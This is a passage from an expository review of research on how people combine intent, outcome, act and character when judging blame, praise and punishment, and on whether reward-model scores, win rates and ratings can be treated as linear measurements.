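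To decide between these explanations, Hommers and Anderson asked ten more students to judge single facts as well as pairs. Learning that the offender had ruined two stamps raised the punishment for an accident and lowered it for malice, which ruled out an adding rule for fault and damage. The results for recompense ruled out a multiplying rule, which requires all the lines on the graph to meet at one point, because the line for a single fact crossed the others at different heights. Averaging explained both results. Ten people is a small sample, but the patterns for pairs of facts appeared again in a third experiment with 18 students, where the order of the facts did not change the rule.

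The averaging rule also helped the researchers separate weight from value, because a new fact with more weight reduces the effects of the other facts more. Information about fault or recompense clearly reduced the other effects, while information about the number of ruined stamps hardly changed them, so damage had little weight. Since damage still had a visible effect despite its small weight, the students must have seen ruining 16 stamps as much worse than ruining 2. Recompense had about four times the effect of damage, even though it only replaced the stamps that the offender had ruined.

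In a fourth experiment, an insurance company sometimes paid for all the stamps. The students assigned more punishment when the insurer paid instead of the offender if the damage was careless or malicious, but who paid made little difference after an accident. Hommers and Anderson concluded that recompense both repairs the victim's loss and counts in favor of an offender who was at fault. They explained the result by giving recompense more weight in some cases than in others. That may be correct, but an averaging rule excludes fewer results the more freely its weights can change between conditions.

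### Wrongness, blame and punishment

People weigh intent and outcome differently depending on the kind of moral judgment they are making, according to evidence reviewed in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015). Judgments of character depend mostly on what a person desires. Someone who has hoped for years that an elderly neighbor will have a fatal heart attack has done nothing wrong, but the wish counts against their character. Judgments of wrongness depend on the action and on the beliefs and desires behind it. Judgments of blame and punishment depend on these as well as on whether the person caused harm and how much.

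In an experiment Cushman published in 2008, participants judged Jenny, a student in a sculpture class who either burns her partner's hand while welding or does not. When she meant no harm, they assigned her substantially more blame and punishment if the hand was burned, but they did not judge her action more wrong.

Cushman's two-process model explains this by proposing that one process evaluates the agent's mental state and another identifies who caused the harm. The first affects all the judgments, while the second affects only blame and punishment. In a factorial plot, the lines for wrongness would be far apart and nearly flat, because intent matters and the outcome does not. The lines for punishment would slope because the outcome matters too. Flat lines are also parallel, so an averaging rule can describe the change from wrongness to punishment as an increase in the weight of outcome.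 The two accounts differ on how many processes produce the judgment, and a table of judgments alone isn't enough to determine that.

Much of this research uses a two-by-two design. In a typical set of stories, someone believes a powder is either sugar or poison, and it turns out to be one or the other. Cushman praises the design's simplicity but argues that it hides too much. "Intent" combines beliefs, desires and a plan, and participants seldom judge any of them apart from an action. Similarly, the agent caused the outcome, and people may care about that as much as about the harm itself. The design also leaves out negligence, which lies between accident and malice.

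How much intent matters may also depend on the kind of wrongdoing, although the evidence for this has weakened. Cushman cites studies in which people readily excused someone who accidentally served a dish containing an allergen, but were much less forgiving of someone who unknowingly slept with a long-lost sibling. This suggested that intent matters less for acts people find impure. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when later experiments gave participants the same information about intent in both kinds of case, intent mattered equally in both.

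### Negligence as a hidden feature

When a story doesn't say how careful someone was, readers may guess. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) argues that readers usually assume an accident involved negligence, and assume more of it when the result is worse. If Jenny accidentally burns her partner's hand, readers may think she should have asked the teacher about the danger or told her partner to wear gloves, and then blame her for carelessness the story didn't mention.

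Guessing at carelessness from an injury can produce an interaction between intent and outcome, even if the reader only adds up points of blame. Suppose a reader gives a nurse 6 points for malice and 2 for an injury. If a well-meaning nurse injures a patient, the reader also suspects carelessness and adds 3 points for it. The injury then adds 5 points for a well-meaning nurse but only 2 for a malicious one.

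| Intent | No injury | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| To help | 0 | 5 |
| To harm | 6 | 8 |

The injury adds five points for the well-meaning nurse and two for the malicious one, so the lines for the two nurses converge. If malice multiplied the effect of harm, the lines would diverge. Researchers can reduce the problem by stating in every case how careful the person was. Hommers and Anderson did this for the accidental and careless offenders in the stamp stories, which makes the parallel lines they found more convincing.

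Nobes and colleagues tested the idea using a story from the 1980s about Peter Garmess, who comes home, hears noises upstairs and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom. The man turns out to be a burglar in one version and a family friend in the other, but Garmess knows the same things in both. When Alicke and Davis (1989) first used the story, the average blame on a 10-point scale was 3.61 for killing the burglar and 5.78 for killing the friend.

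Later researchers gave Garmess either a gun or a baseball bat, on the assumption that using a gun was more negligent. Their results for blame were inconsistent:

- Enzle and Hawkins (1992) found that the victim's identity mattered only when Garmess used a gun.
- Mazzocco and colleagues (2004) found that it mattered with either weapon.
- In their first experiment, with 300 participants, Nobes and colleagues found that it mattered only when he used a bat.

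It is hard to draw a combination rule from an interaction that disappears in one replication and reverses in another. One possible reason for the reversal is that most participants in the newest study were British and may have thought that using a gun was so bad that the victim's identity added little. Outcomes also strongly affected perceived negligence in that study. After allowing for the other factors, the victim's identity explained about 19% of the variation in ratings of Garmess's negligence, while the choice of weapon explained about 4%, even though the researchers had intended the weapon to change those ratings.

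In a second experiment, with 241 participants, Nobes and colleagues made the contrasts larger. Garmess either carried a weapon or did not, and the man upstairs was either harmed or unharmed. Participants' judgments of punishment, blame and wrongness still depended strongly on how negligent they thought Garmess was. The outcome now also had a strong effect on punishment that perceived negligence did not explain. Participants usually assigned high punishment only when the outcome was bad and they thought Garmess was negligent.

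Nobes and Martin had found the same combination in 2022 with a story about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid sticks, 3.1% of participants gave her a jail sentence. When it hid two children, 79.8% wanted her jailed for several months or more. When the researchers also varied how careful she was, most participants assigned severe punishment only to a negligent driver who hit the children. Their judgments of blame and wrongness depended mainly on whether she was negligent. In judgments of punishment, fault and harm amplify each other, as they would under a multiplying rule. A configural rule that allows severe punishment only when both are present would give much the same result.

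In the culpable control model of Alicke and his colleagues, the negligence ratings would be a result of blame rather than a cause of it. A bad outcome makes people want to blame someone, and they then describe the person as negligent to justify the blame. Ratings of negligence and blame taken from the same people can't show which came first. Experiments that state how careful the agent was show that negligence affects judgment, but they don't show that people infer negligence before they blame.

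### Praise and blame

Kupfer and colleagues report that intent generally matters less for praise than for blame. People blame someone much less for a harmful outcome that the person could not control, but they do not reduce praise in the same way when a helpful outcome was beyond the person's control. Motives still affect praise, since people give more of it for helping out of concern for others than for doing the same thing for personal gain.

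This is hard to reconcile with Surber's results. If people average intent and outcome, and give harm more weight than benefit, intent should make less difference when the outcome is harmful, but the studies of praise and blame found that it made more difference. The discrepancy may come from the questions, because praise and blame are rated on separate scales, and a step on one need not equal a step on the other.

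*Moral Bookkeeping* (Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers, 2023) puts praise and blame on one scale, from −10 for the most blame to 10 for the most praise. It starts from a well-known story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which a company chairman hears that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment, says he doesn't care about the environment, and goes ahead. In another version, the program helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent. People blame him heavily for the harm but give him little praise for the help.

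Douven and colleagues suggested that people judge the outcome and the indifference separately, then add the two judgments. If so, people add two negative judgments in the harmful case, and a positive and a negative one in the helpful case. They wrote two similar stories, about a mayor and a president, so that each of their 251 participants could judge an outcome alone, an attitude alone and a combination without seeing the same story twice. They did not test whether people average the two judgments instead of adding them, but their average ratings allow that comparison. The sums and means below are calculated from those ratings.

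| Description | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | −1.58 | 5.34 |
| Indifference alone | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| Sum of the two | −4.83 | 2.09 |
| Mean of the two | −2.42 | 1.05 |
| Actual rating of both together | −3.34 | 1.58 |

Both actual ratings fall between the sum and the mean. Douven and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings and the sums, and a Bayesian test favored "no difference" by about 8 to 1. However, that test pooled the harmful and helpful cases, where the sum errs in opposite directions, and it compared adding only with the general alternative that the sum is wrong, not with averaging.

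The slopes give some support to averaging. Changing the side effect from harmful to helpful raised the rating by 6.92 points when participants knew only the outcome, but by 4.92 when they also knew about the indifference. If participants were adding intent and outcome, the two increases would be equal. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is only suggestive. A crossover could have distinguished adding from averaging, but participants rated indifference below both outcomes, so under either rule, mentioning it should lower both judgments. The researchers would have needed an attitude that participants rated between the two outcomes.

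In the stories that tested outcome alone, the decision-maker did not know there would be a side effect. Participants still gave considerable praise when the side effect was good, and they gave more praise for an unforeseen benefit than blame for an unforeseen harm. This is also surprising because most philosophers hold that praise requires a good intention but blame does not require a bad one.

### Age and culture

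The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget started this line of research in the 1930s by asking children about misbehavior. Young children said it was worse to spill a large pool of ink by accident than to make a tiny stain on purpose, while older children said the reverse. Because the accident always came with more damage, their answers show only which difference mattered more to them, not how they combined intent and damage.

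Hommers and Anderson report that in factorial studies, children as young as four follow the same averaging rules as adults, and that Hommers found similar results in Germany. But the values and weights change with age. Damage had less effect on younger children's judgments than on older children's, contrary to what Piaget's account would suggest. Recompense had even more effect on younger children's judgments than on adults'. Some preschoolers rated an offender who replaced half of a large number of stamps better than one who replaced half of a small number.

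Kupfer and colleagues report that at about four or five, children begin to distinguish accidental from intentional harm when judging wrongness, but their judgments of punishment depend on outcomes until about seven. People aged about 60 to 90 condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do, and they also infer more negligence. Distraction also makes people at other ages harsher toward accidents, but it does not change how they judge failed attempts to do harm, so it affects the accidental-harm cell of the two-by-two table more than the others.

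The weight people give to intent varies across cultures, but researchers have rarely tested the rule people use to combine intent with outcome. Barrett and colleagues (2016) found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did. In another study, the Yasawan people of Fiji judged accidental harm more severely than failed attempts to cause harm. The researchers concluded that outcomes mattered more to Yasawans than intentions.

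Nobes and colleagues think negligence may explain the Fijian result. In one story, a man trips at a crowded party and his hand hits a seated guest in the face, badly bruising the guest's eye. Participants who expect people to watch where they are going could blame him for clumsiness without ignoring his intentions. The researchers did not vary how careful the man was, so their data fit either explanation.

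### Which rule fits which question?

The evidence best supports averaging of intent and outcome for gratitude, and for blame or punishment when the cases differ in the amount of harm and the story includes how careful the person was. Judgments of wrongness depend mostly on intent and negligence, and the outcome has little direct effect. Severe punishment seems to require both fault and serious harm. For praise, the evidence does not yet show whether people add or average.

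The question participants were asked explains why outcome matters more in some studies than in others. It can't explain why Hommers and Anderson found parallel lines for fault and damage while Nobes and Martin found that the two amplified each other, because both studies asked about punishment. The range of cases is a more likely reason. Hommers and Anderson's stamp collector always ruined at least two stamps, whereas Nobes and Martin's driver hit either two children or only sticks. If people refuse to punish severely without serious harm, the interaction will appear mainly in studies that include a harmless case, and the stamp studies had none.

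The response scale may also contribute. Hommers and Anderson trained their participants to use a rating scale in equal steps, but jail sentences have no such steps. If two careful drivers get one and two months, and two negligent drivers get ten and twenty, the lines spread apart on a plot of months but are parallel on a plot of the logarithm of months. The leaf-pile study therefore shows that fault and harm amplify each other in the jail sentences people choose, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in people's sense of what the driver deserves.

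Averaging over people can hide differences too. Suppose severe harm raises everyone's blame ratings by four points, except that a fifth of participants ignore the harm after an accident. The average increase is then 3.2 points for accidents and 4 for the other intents, and a small study could easily miss the difference. A group can even appear to follow a rule that none of its members uses, as in the earlier example of labelers who disagree. If half the participants judge only by intent and half only by outcome, their mean judgments match an equal-weight average exactly. This probably doesn't explain Leon's results, because his individual analyses showed that most participants combined the two features themselves. It is harder to rule out for Hommers and Anderson's parallel lines, because they plotted group means.

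## What happens to human judgments when the act is varied too?

Studies of intent and outcome usually keep the act much the same. The stamp collector ruins stamps in every version, and a man dies in every version of the original Garmess story, whoever he turns out to be. The philosopher Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues also varied the act, in experiments similar to the nurse cases. In most of their stories the act mattered more than the outcome, and a good act usually earned more credit when a good person did it. Neither result held everywhere. What they called "agent" was also usually the person's character rather than their intent.

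### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

According to the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, people quickly and mostly unconsciously evaluate the agent, the deed and the consequence, and combine these evaluations into one moral judgment. The agent component covers a person's character and intentions, while the deed and the consequence correspond to act type and outcome. The three components parallel virtue ethics, which looks at character, deontology, which looks at duties and rules, and consequentialism, which looks at results.

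The model's formulas use only plus and minus signs. For example, a good agent and a good deed may together outweigh a bad consequence and produce a positive judgment. The formulas don't specify how the components combine, because adding, averaging and multiplying could all give the same sign. The main prediction is that improving any one component improves the judgment.

Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested this prediction in *Deciphering moral intuition* with stories that had a good and a bad version of each component, giving eight combinations. In one story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. For the past couple of years he has been either "cheating on" or "loyal to" his wife. He decides either to "lie to her this time" or to "tell her the truth". Two weeks later he learns either that he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms, or that he is "healthy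 and it was a false alarm".

### Honesty earns more credit for a loyal husband

In Experiment 1, 525 people read all eight versions in random order. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. After each one, they rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, telling the truth raised the rating by 4.44 points, loyalty by 1.86 and the false alarm by 0.55.

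When the analysis allowed each pair of features to interact, loyalty and honesty together added 1.22 points beyond their separate effects. The false alarm's interaction was 0.36 with loyalty and −0.34 with honesty. There was no reliable three-way interaction.

The published coefficients give a prediction for every cell. The unfaithful man who lies and whose wife falls ill scores 2.04. For a loyal man who tells the truth and whose wife falls ill, the prediction is

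2.04 + 1.07 + 3.98 + 1.22 = 8.31

Here 1.07 and 3.98 are the effects of loyalty and honesty when the other two features are bad, and 1.22 is the extra credit for having both. Each cell of the table gives this prediction first, then that of the researchers' purely additive equation.

| Husband | Lies, wife ill | Lies, false alarm | Tells truth, wife ill | Tells truth, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
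| Unfaithful | 2.04 / 1.74 | 2.58 / 2.29 | 6.03 / 6.18 | 6.22 / 6.73 |
| Loyal | 3.11 / 3.60 | 4.01 / 4.15 | 8.31 / 8.04 | 8.87 / 8.59 |

The additive equation is never off by much more than half a point, although the cells span nearly seven points. Including the interactions raised the share of variation explained within each person's ratings only from 53% to 54%. But the additive equation misses a sizable interaction between loyalty and honesty. If the wife falls ill, loyalty adds 1.07 points to the rating of a man who lies and 2.29 to the rating of a man who tells the truth.

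Dubljević and colleagues suggest that a good deed by a good person looks like part of a stable disposition, so it earns more credit than a single good deed by someone unreliable. Some people who read the story in a pilot test thought the man who lied might have been faithful only because he had no chance to cheat. If many readers think this, the lie changes what his loyalty means, which is the kind of configural effect that Anderson thought was rare.

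Another possible explanation is the rating scale. The unfaithful liar is already rated near the bottom, so any readers who wanted to rate him further below the loyal liar had little room to do so. This would make loyalty look less important among liars even if people were adding the two factors together.

The distributive rule, in which character scales both the deed and the outcome, comes closest to these results among the rules for three features. Loyalty multiplies the effect of honesty by about 1.3 and the effect of the false alarm by about 1.7. The rule requires these factors to be equal, but the second is very uncertain because the outcome's effect is so small. The rule also allows no interaction between honesty and the false alarm, so the small negative interaction between them counts against it.

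### One version per reader

People who read all eight versions can see which details change, and may try to treat each one consistently. So in Experiment 2, each of 786 new participants read only one version of the syphilis story. The average effects were similar, at 4.17 for honesty, 2.05 for loyalty and 1.21 for the false alarm, but the effects departed further from simple addition, including a three-way interaction of −2.08.

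The extra rating that loyalty earned, worked out from the coefficients, ranged from almost nothing to more than three points:

| | Wife ill | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Husband lies | 0.06 | 1.48 |
| Husband tells truth | 3.45 | 2.78 |

A loyal man whose wife fell ill after he lied got almost no credit for his loyalty. The distributive rule fits these judgments badly. It predicts that loyalty multiplies the value of honesty by the same factor whatever the outcome, but the factor was 2.2 when the wife was ill and 1.4 after a false alarm. The limits of the scale may again be partly responsible, because the cell averages ran from 1.9 to 8.8.

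The large effect of honesty also appeared in Iran, in a similar story about HIV. *Moral violations lead to demeaning* (Taqipanahi, Erfani Haromi and colleagues, 2025) always described the agent as a person with a long-standing addiction and varied only the act and the outcome. The 272 participants gave ratings on a 9-point scale. Lying received an average of 1.85 when the spouse fell ill and 2.75 when there was a false alarm, while telling the truth received 7.30 and 7.68. Honesty raised the average rating by about 5.2 points, and the better outcome raised it by about 0.6. As in the American study, the outcome made less difference when the person had been honest.

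### When lives are at stake

Participants in Experiment 2 also read one version of a story about a hijacked plane. A jewel thief is threatening the pilot and passengers with a gun, and one passenger is a martial arts instructor. The instructor wants either to keep the stolen jewels or to protect innocent people. He either cripples the thief with a blow or calms him down, and the pilot and passengers either die or survive.

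This time the outcome had the largest effect, at 2.93 points. Calming the thief added 1.46 points and the better motive only 0.50. The interactions changed too. A good motive no longer made a good deed count for more, and the deed's effect was about a point smaller when everyone survived than when they died. The highest average in any condition was 9.24 out of 10, so the scale's upper limit may explain some of that difference.

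The outcome probably mattered more because death is much worse than a curable illness. Readers may also have treated the deaths as evidence about the act. They know from the story that a gunshot could bring down the plane, so the instructor's attack looks reckless if everyone dies after it. Readers of the Garmess story similarly took a worse result as a sign of greater negligence.

People also differed in how much weight they gave the outcome. Dubljević and colleagues had already measured how much each participant cared about consequences in general. Survival raised the rating by about 3.9 points for people one standard deviation above the average on this measure, and by about 2.0 points for those one standard deviation below it.

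### A bad deed can cancel the rest

*Cooperative behavior in the workplace* (Sattler, Dubljević and Racine, 2023) tested whether people simply add up the three components. Its participants, 1,349 employed people in Germany, read a story about Alexandra, who is preparing for a group task at a struggling company. She is known for being either lazy or dedicated. She either takes a small dose of the illegal amphetamine "speed" or reads up on customers and the market. Because of her preparation, her group's ideas turn out either worse or better than other groups'.

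Each participant read one version and rated how morally acceptable Alexandra's conduct was, again from 1 to 10. The fitted equation gives these predictions:

| Alexandra | Worse ideas | Better ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, takes speed | 2.59 | 2.74 |
| Dedicated, takes speed | 2.62 | 2.77 |
| Lazy, reads documents | 4.10 | 6.54 |
| Dedicated, reads documents | 5.10 | 7.54 |

When Alexandra took the drug, neither her character nor the result made a noticeable difference. When she prepared properly, dedication added one point and better ideas added 2.4. This could be a veto, where the bad deed cancels the effect of the other features, or multiplication, where the bad deed has a value near zero. Two levels of each feature are too few to tell which. The equal steps within each half of the table are also partly an assumption, because the equation had no term for an interaction between character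 and outcome.

The bottom of the scale may again have squeezed the ratings together, since many participants must have given the drug-taking versions the lowest possible rating. But Sattler and colleagues also asked whether participants would want to work with Alexandra, and the answers suggest that the scale's limit is not the whole explanation. For the drug-taking versions, these answers had nearly the same low average and the same spread as the moral ratings, yet better ideas raised them by about 0.8 points. People seem to have cared about the result when choosing a teammate but ignored it when judging the drug use.

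Participants rated reading the documents 2.4 points less acceptable when the ideas turned out worse. This is odd for a moral judgment, since people wouldn't normally call diligent preparation immoral because it failed. Some participants may have been rating how well Alexandra did her job.

### Drivers in text and on film

Two later papers studied judgments of ordinary driving, to help design self-driving cars that behave as people think they should. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school when a traffic light turns yellow. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash.

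Stopping at the light raised the abusive parent's rating from 2.87 to 4.67 and the caring parent's from 4.59 to 7.77. Arriving safely raised the abusive parent's rating by 0.8 points and the caring parent's by 2.1. As in the syphilis story, good character increased the credit for both a good deed and a good outcome.

In the second story, a man drove his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. The three features together explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings, no better than chance, so Pflanzer and colleagues dropped the story and repeated their tests on the school run alone. Dropping it may have been sensible if readers didn't notice the features as intended, but the clearest results therefore rest on a single story.

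Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) nevertheless reused both stories, slightly adapted, in *Goodness behind a wheel*. For their first study, they recruited 457 professional ethicists through the mailing list of a bioethics journal. Of these, 231 read the stories and 226 watched them as computer-animated clips.

The act had opposite effects in the two groups. Readers gave drivers who kept the traffic rule an average of 3.79 and drivers who broke it 5.17. Viewers gave them 4.94 and 3.28, respectively. With the groups combined, the difference was only 0.14 points, so the rule appeared hardly to matter.

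Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the ethicists' preference. They suggest that the ethicists may have seen running a stop sign as breaking a mere convention, especially compared with the driver's character and the crash. That might explain why the ethicists didn't care about the rule, but not why they preferred drivers who broke it. The philosophers in 2025 also read almost the same text, and they strongly favored obeying the rule. The reversal needs to be replicated before anyone draws a lesson about traffic rules from it.

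The effect of the outcome also differed. Avoiding a collision added 1.97 points in text but only 0.13 on film, while the effect of character rose from 1.06 points to 3.72. The clips opened with scenes of cruelty or kindness, which may have overshadowed a minor accident later.

The second study in the 2026 paper had no text group and showed no reversal. In this study, 146 students watched five driving stories on a 360-degree screen. Good character raised their personal ratings by 3.27 points, keeping the rule by 0.88 and avoiding a collision by 0.73. The researchers left out the all-good and all-bad versions, leaving six of the eight combinations. Six averages are too few to determine seven unknowns (an overall level, three separate effects and three two-way interactions). The study shows that each feature mattered, but it is poorly suited to finding how people combine them.

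### Which results depend on the story?

The next table compares the average effects on the 10-point scale. The figures for the workplace and the school run come from the published averages and coefficients.

| Story and participants | What "agent" varied | Agent | Deed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis, Experiment 1 | Past fidelity | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Syphilis, Experiment 2 | Past fidelity | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
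| Hijacked plane | Motive | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |
| Workplace | Lazy or dedicated | 0.51 | 3.14 | 1.29 |
| School run, philosophers | Caring or abusive parent | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Driving in text, ethicists | Kind or cruel driver | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
| Driving on film, ethicists | Kind or cruel driver | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| Driving on film, students | Good or bad character | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

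Neither a better agent nor a better outcome ever lowered the average rating, and a better deed lowered it only once. The order of importance is much less stable, since each of the three features comes first somewhere in the table. This is partly because the levels of each feature differ from story to story. For example, lying about a serious disease is a worse deed than speeding up at a yellow light.

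The interaction between character and deed is the best supported. In the syphilis, workplace and school-run stories, a good deed had more effect on judgments when the person had good character, but this did not happen in the hijacked-plane story. The interaction between deed and outcome is less consistent. A good outcome reduced the deed's effect in the plane story and slightly reduced it in Experiment 1, but increased it by 2.3 points in the workplace story. The deed led to the outcome in both the workplace and plane stories, so a causal link can't explain why their results differ.

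There are also few stories to generalize from. Dubljević and colleagues began with seven and used two. They dropped one as implausible, two because people found them unclear, and two because readers did not judge the individual components good or bad as intended. This selection makes the experiments cleaner, but it also makes every component more likely to affect the final judgment. All these experiments except the Iranian study come from overlapping teams that include Dubljević. An independent set of stories would be a stronger test.

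### Character and intent are different features

Intent is what a person wants a particular act to achieve, while character is how the person tends to behave in general. The two often go together, but a nurse with a history of cruelty may still give a drug in order to help. The ADC model puts both under "agent". For example, Sattler and colleagues write about Alexandra's "intentions", although their story describes her only as lazy or dedicated. She may want the group to succeed in either case.

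Some versions of the agent include deeds, such as cheating on a spouse or abusing a child. When researchers then ask how acceptable "what the man did" was, participants may count the affair or the abuse in their answer. Part of the agent's effect would then be a reaction to a second bad act. This is a particular problem for the driving films, which show the cruelty before the driver reaches the traffic light.

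The questionnaire that Dubljević and colleagues used to measure sympathy for virtue ethics has the opposite problem. Its items cover whether people care about intentions, goals, aims, motives and interests, and none mentions character. People who scored high reacted more strongly to the husband's past fidelity, which is not an intention, but they did not react reliably more strongly to the instructor's motive on the plane, which is much closer to an intention.

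That motive is the only clear case of intent in the table, and it had the smallest agent effect, but this is weak evidence that intent matters little. The instructor may want the jewels, but he isn't trying to kill anyone, and stopping the hijacker is useful whatever his reason. None of these stories has a case like a nurse who follows the protocol while hoping to injure a patient, which would be much harder to judge.

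## Can a reward score be treated as a measurement?

Parallel lines are evidence of an adding rule only if the response scale is linear. This was already a concern in the human studies, where some ratings crowded near the bottom of the scale. Reward scores have no fixed floor or ceiling, and training makes the gap between two scores represent the predicted log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other, but only when both responses are to the same prompt. If the prompt states some of the features of a case, training does not fully determine how those features affect the score.

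### Win rates can create an interaction

Researchers often turn preferences into win rates, the share of comparisons that a response wins against a fixed reference. Suppose a reward model adds two points for a good intent and two for a good outcome. The four combinations of intent and outcome then score 0, 2, 2 and 4. The next table gives their predicted win rates against three references and the interaction contrast, which is zero when a good intent raises the win rate by the same amount whether the outcome is good or bad.

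| Score of the reference | Neither good | Good intent only | Good outcome only | Both good | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Against a reference with a score of 0, a good outcome raises the win rate by 38 percentage points when the intent is bad and by only 10 when it is good. Against a reference with a score of 4, the outcome seems to matter more when the intent is good. The reward model is the same in both comparisons, and the apparent interactions arise because a win rate must stay between 0 and 1, so the same two-point increase in score changes it less near either end.

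Loftus (1978) pointed out in *On interpretation of interactions* that when an experiment measures the probability of a response, researchers have to specify how that probability relates to what they want to know before they interpret an interaction. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call an interaction removable if it appears or disappears depending on the choice of scale. They warn about yes-or-no outcomes and about rating scales with a floor or ceiling. The lowest ratings of the lying husband and of Alexandra have this floor problem.

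Win rates can be corrected by taking their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which turns the first row of the table back into 0, 2, 2 and 4. But when the rates come from real choices, this correction is unreliable near 0 and 1. A response that wins 48 of 50 comparisons has log-odds of 3.2, one that wins 49 has 3.9, and one that wins all 50 has infinite log-odds, so a single choice could create an interaction or hide one. Using a reference from the middle of the range keeps most of the rates away from 0 and 1.

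### What rescaling can and can't remove

A logarithm does the same for multiplication. *On rescaling data to fit the model* (Birnbaum, 1982) gives a made-up table in which each step along a row or down a column doubles the number. Here each cell shows the original number and then its rescaled value, the base-2 logarithm of the original divided by 100.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
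| Row 1 | 25 / −2 | 50 / −1 | 100 / 0 |
| Row 2 | 50 / −1 | 100 / 0 | 200 / 1 |
| Row 3 | 100 / 0 | 200 / 1 | 400 / 2 |

When plotted, the original numbers form a fan and the rescaled numbers form parallel lines, so rescaling removes the interaction without changing the order of the nine cells.

A crossover is different. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Intent | Skips a check | Follows the protocol |
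|---|---|---|
| To help | 3 | 5 |
| To harm | −2 | −4 |

Following the protocol raises the kind nurse's score from 3 to 5 and lowers the malicious nurse's from −2 to −4. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves these opposite effects. An additive rule requires following the protocol to move both scores in the same direction, so it can't fit them on any such scale.

People's judgments can cross over in this way. In *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* (Birnbaum, 1974), 130 students rated how much they would like people described by two adjectives. They preferred an aggressive person to a hesitant one when both were honest, but preferred the hesitant person when both were rude. Birnbaum suggested that an adjective such as "aggressive" can work like an adverb and strengthen the other trait. Likewise, a self-confident malicious person seemed worse than a shy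 malicious one, presumably because the confident person is more likely to act on the malice.

### Tests that use only order

Conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out in 1964, tests a combination rule using only the order of the cells. In 1971 David Krantz and Amos Tversky described conditions that the order must meet if people are adding, multiplying or following one of the mixed rules.

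One condition for adding is independence, which means that if one row scores higher than another in any column, it must score higher in every column. The crossover above violates this. Another of Birnbaum's made-up tables shows that a program that searches for the best rescaling can hide such a violation if it is allowed to create ties.

| Row | Original scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
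| 2 | 5, 8 | 6, 8 |
| 3 | 6, 7 | 6, 8 |
| 4 | 9, 10 | 10, 12 |

Row 3 is higher than row 2 in the first column and lower in the second. The program raises the 5 to 6 and the 7 to 8, which makes the two rows identical and the whole table perfectly additive. Researchers should therefore look for such crossovers in the original scores before rescaling them.

A table can satisfy independence even when no additive model can reproduce its order. The numbers here are ranks, from 1 for the worst case to 9 for the best.

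| Intent | Patient is injured | No change | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To harm | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| To save time | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| To help | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks cannot come from adding a score for intent to a score for outcome, even though every row improves from left to right and every column improves from top to bottom. The malicious nurse whose patient does not change (rank 3) ranks above the hurried nurse who injures a patient (rank 2). If the scores are added, going from "injured" to "no change" must therefore raise the total more than going from "to harm" to "to save time". Similarly, the hurried nurse whose patient recovers (8) ranks above the helpful nurse whose patient does not change (7), so going from "no change" to "recovers" must raise it more than going from "to save time" to "to help". Together, these inequalities imply that going from "injured" to "recovers" raises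 the total more than going from "to harm" to "to help". The malicious nurse whose patient recovers should then rank above the helpful nurse who injures a patient, but their ranks are 5 and 6. The condition that fails here is called double cancellation, because the middle levels, "no change" and "to save time", cancel when the two inequalities are added.

Order tests are safe but sometimes very lenient. In the first syphilis experiment, loyalty and honesty had a sizable interaction. Yet the eight predicted ratings fall in exactly the order an adding rule would give if the false alarm were worth 1 point, loyalty 2 and honesty 4, so a suitable rescaling would make them perfectly additive. The same is true of the ratings for Alexandra, with dedication worth 1, better ideas 2 and reading the documents 4, even though taking the drug seemed to cancel everything else. But the order of her ratings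 depends on differences as small as 0.03 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

### The dispute over ratings

By Birnbaum's account, Krantz, Tversky and their co-authors thought that whenever rescaling can remove an interaction, researchers should attribute the interaction to the response scale and keep the adding rule. Anderson wanted to keep the ratings, arguing that a few simple precautions make them linear and that the parallelism test checks both this linearity and the adding rule. He added that functional measurement had worked in many areas of psychology, while conjoint measurement had "virtually zero empirical success" because nobody had solved the technical problems of analyzing choices.

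Birnbaum thought experiments could settle the matter. In his 1974 study, 300 students rated pairs of adjectives, 100 for each of three sets of 25 pairs. The plotted lines fanned out in every set, because a second trait made less difference when the first was bad. Rescaling the ratings cut the interaction from 5.0% of the variation to 0.4%, so this experiment alone couldn't show whether the students were combining the traits nonadditively or using the scale unevenly.

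He then changed how students responded. They used a reversed scale, a 20-point scale with defined ends, marks on a line, or a list from which they chose an equally likable pair. The plotted lines fanned out each time. In a third experiment, 90 students used a nine-point scale for two tasks. When they rated the difference in likableness between two people with one trait each, the lines were nearly parallel, as expected if students were subtracting and the scale was linear. When they rated one person with both traits, the lines fanned out again. Any rescaling that made the second set of lines parallel would have made the first set no longer parallel.

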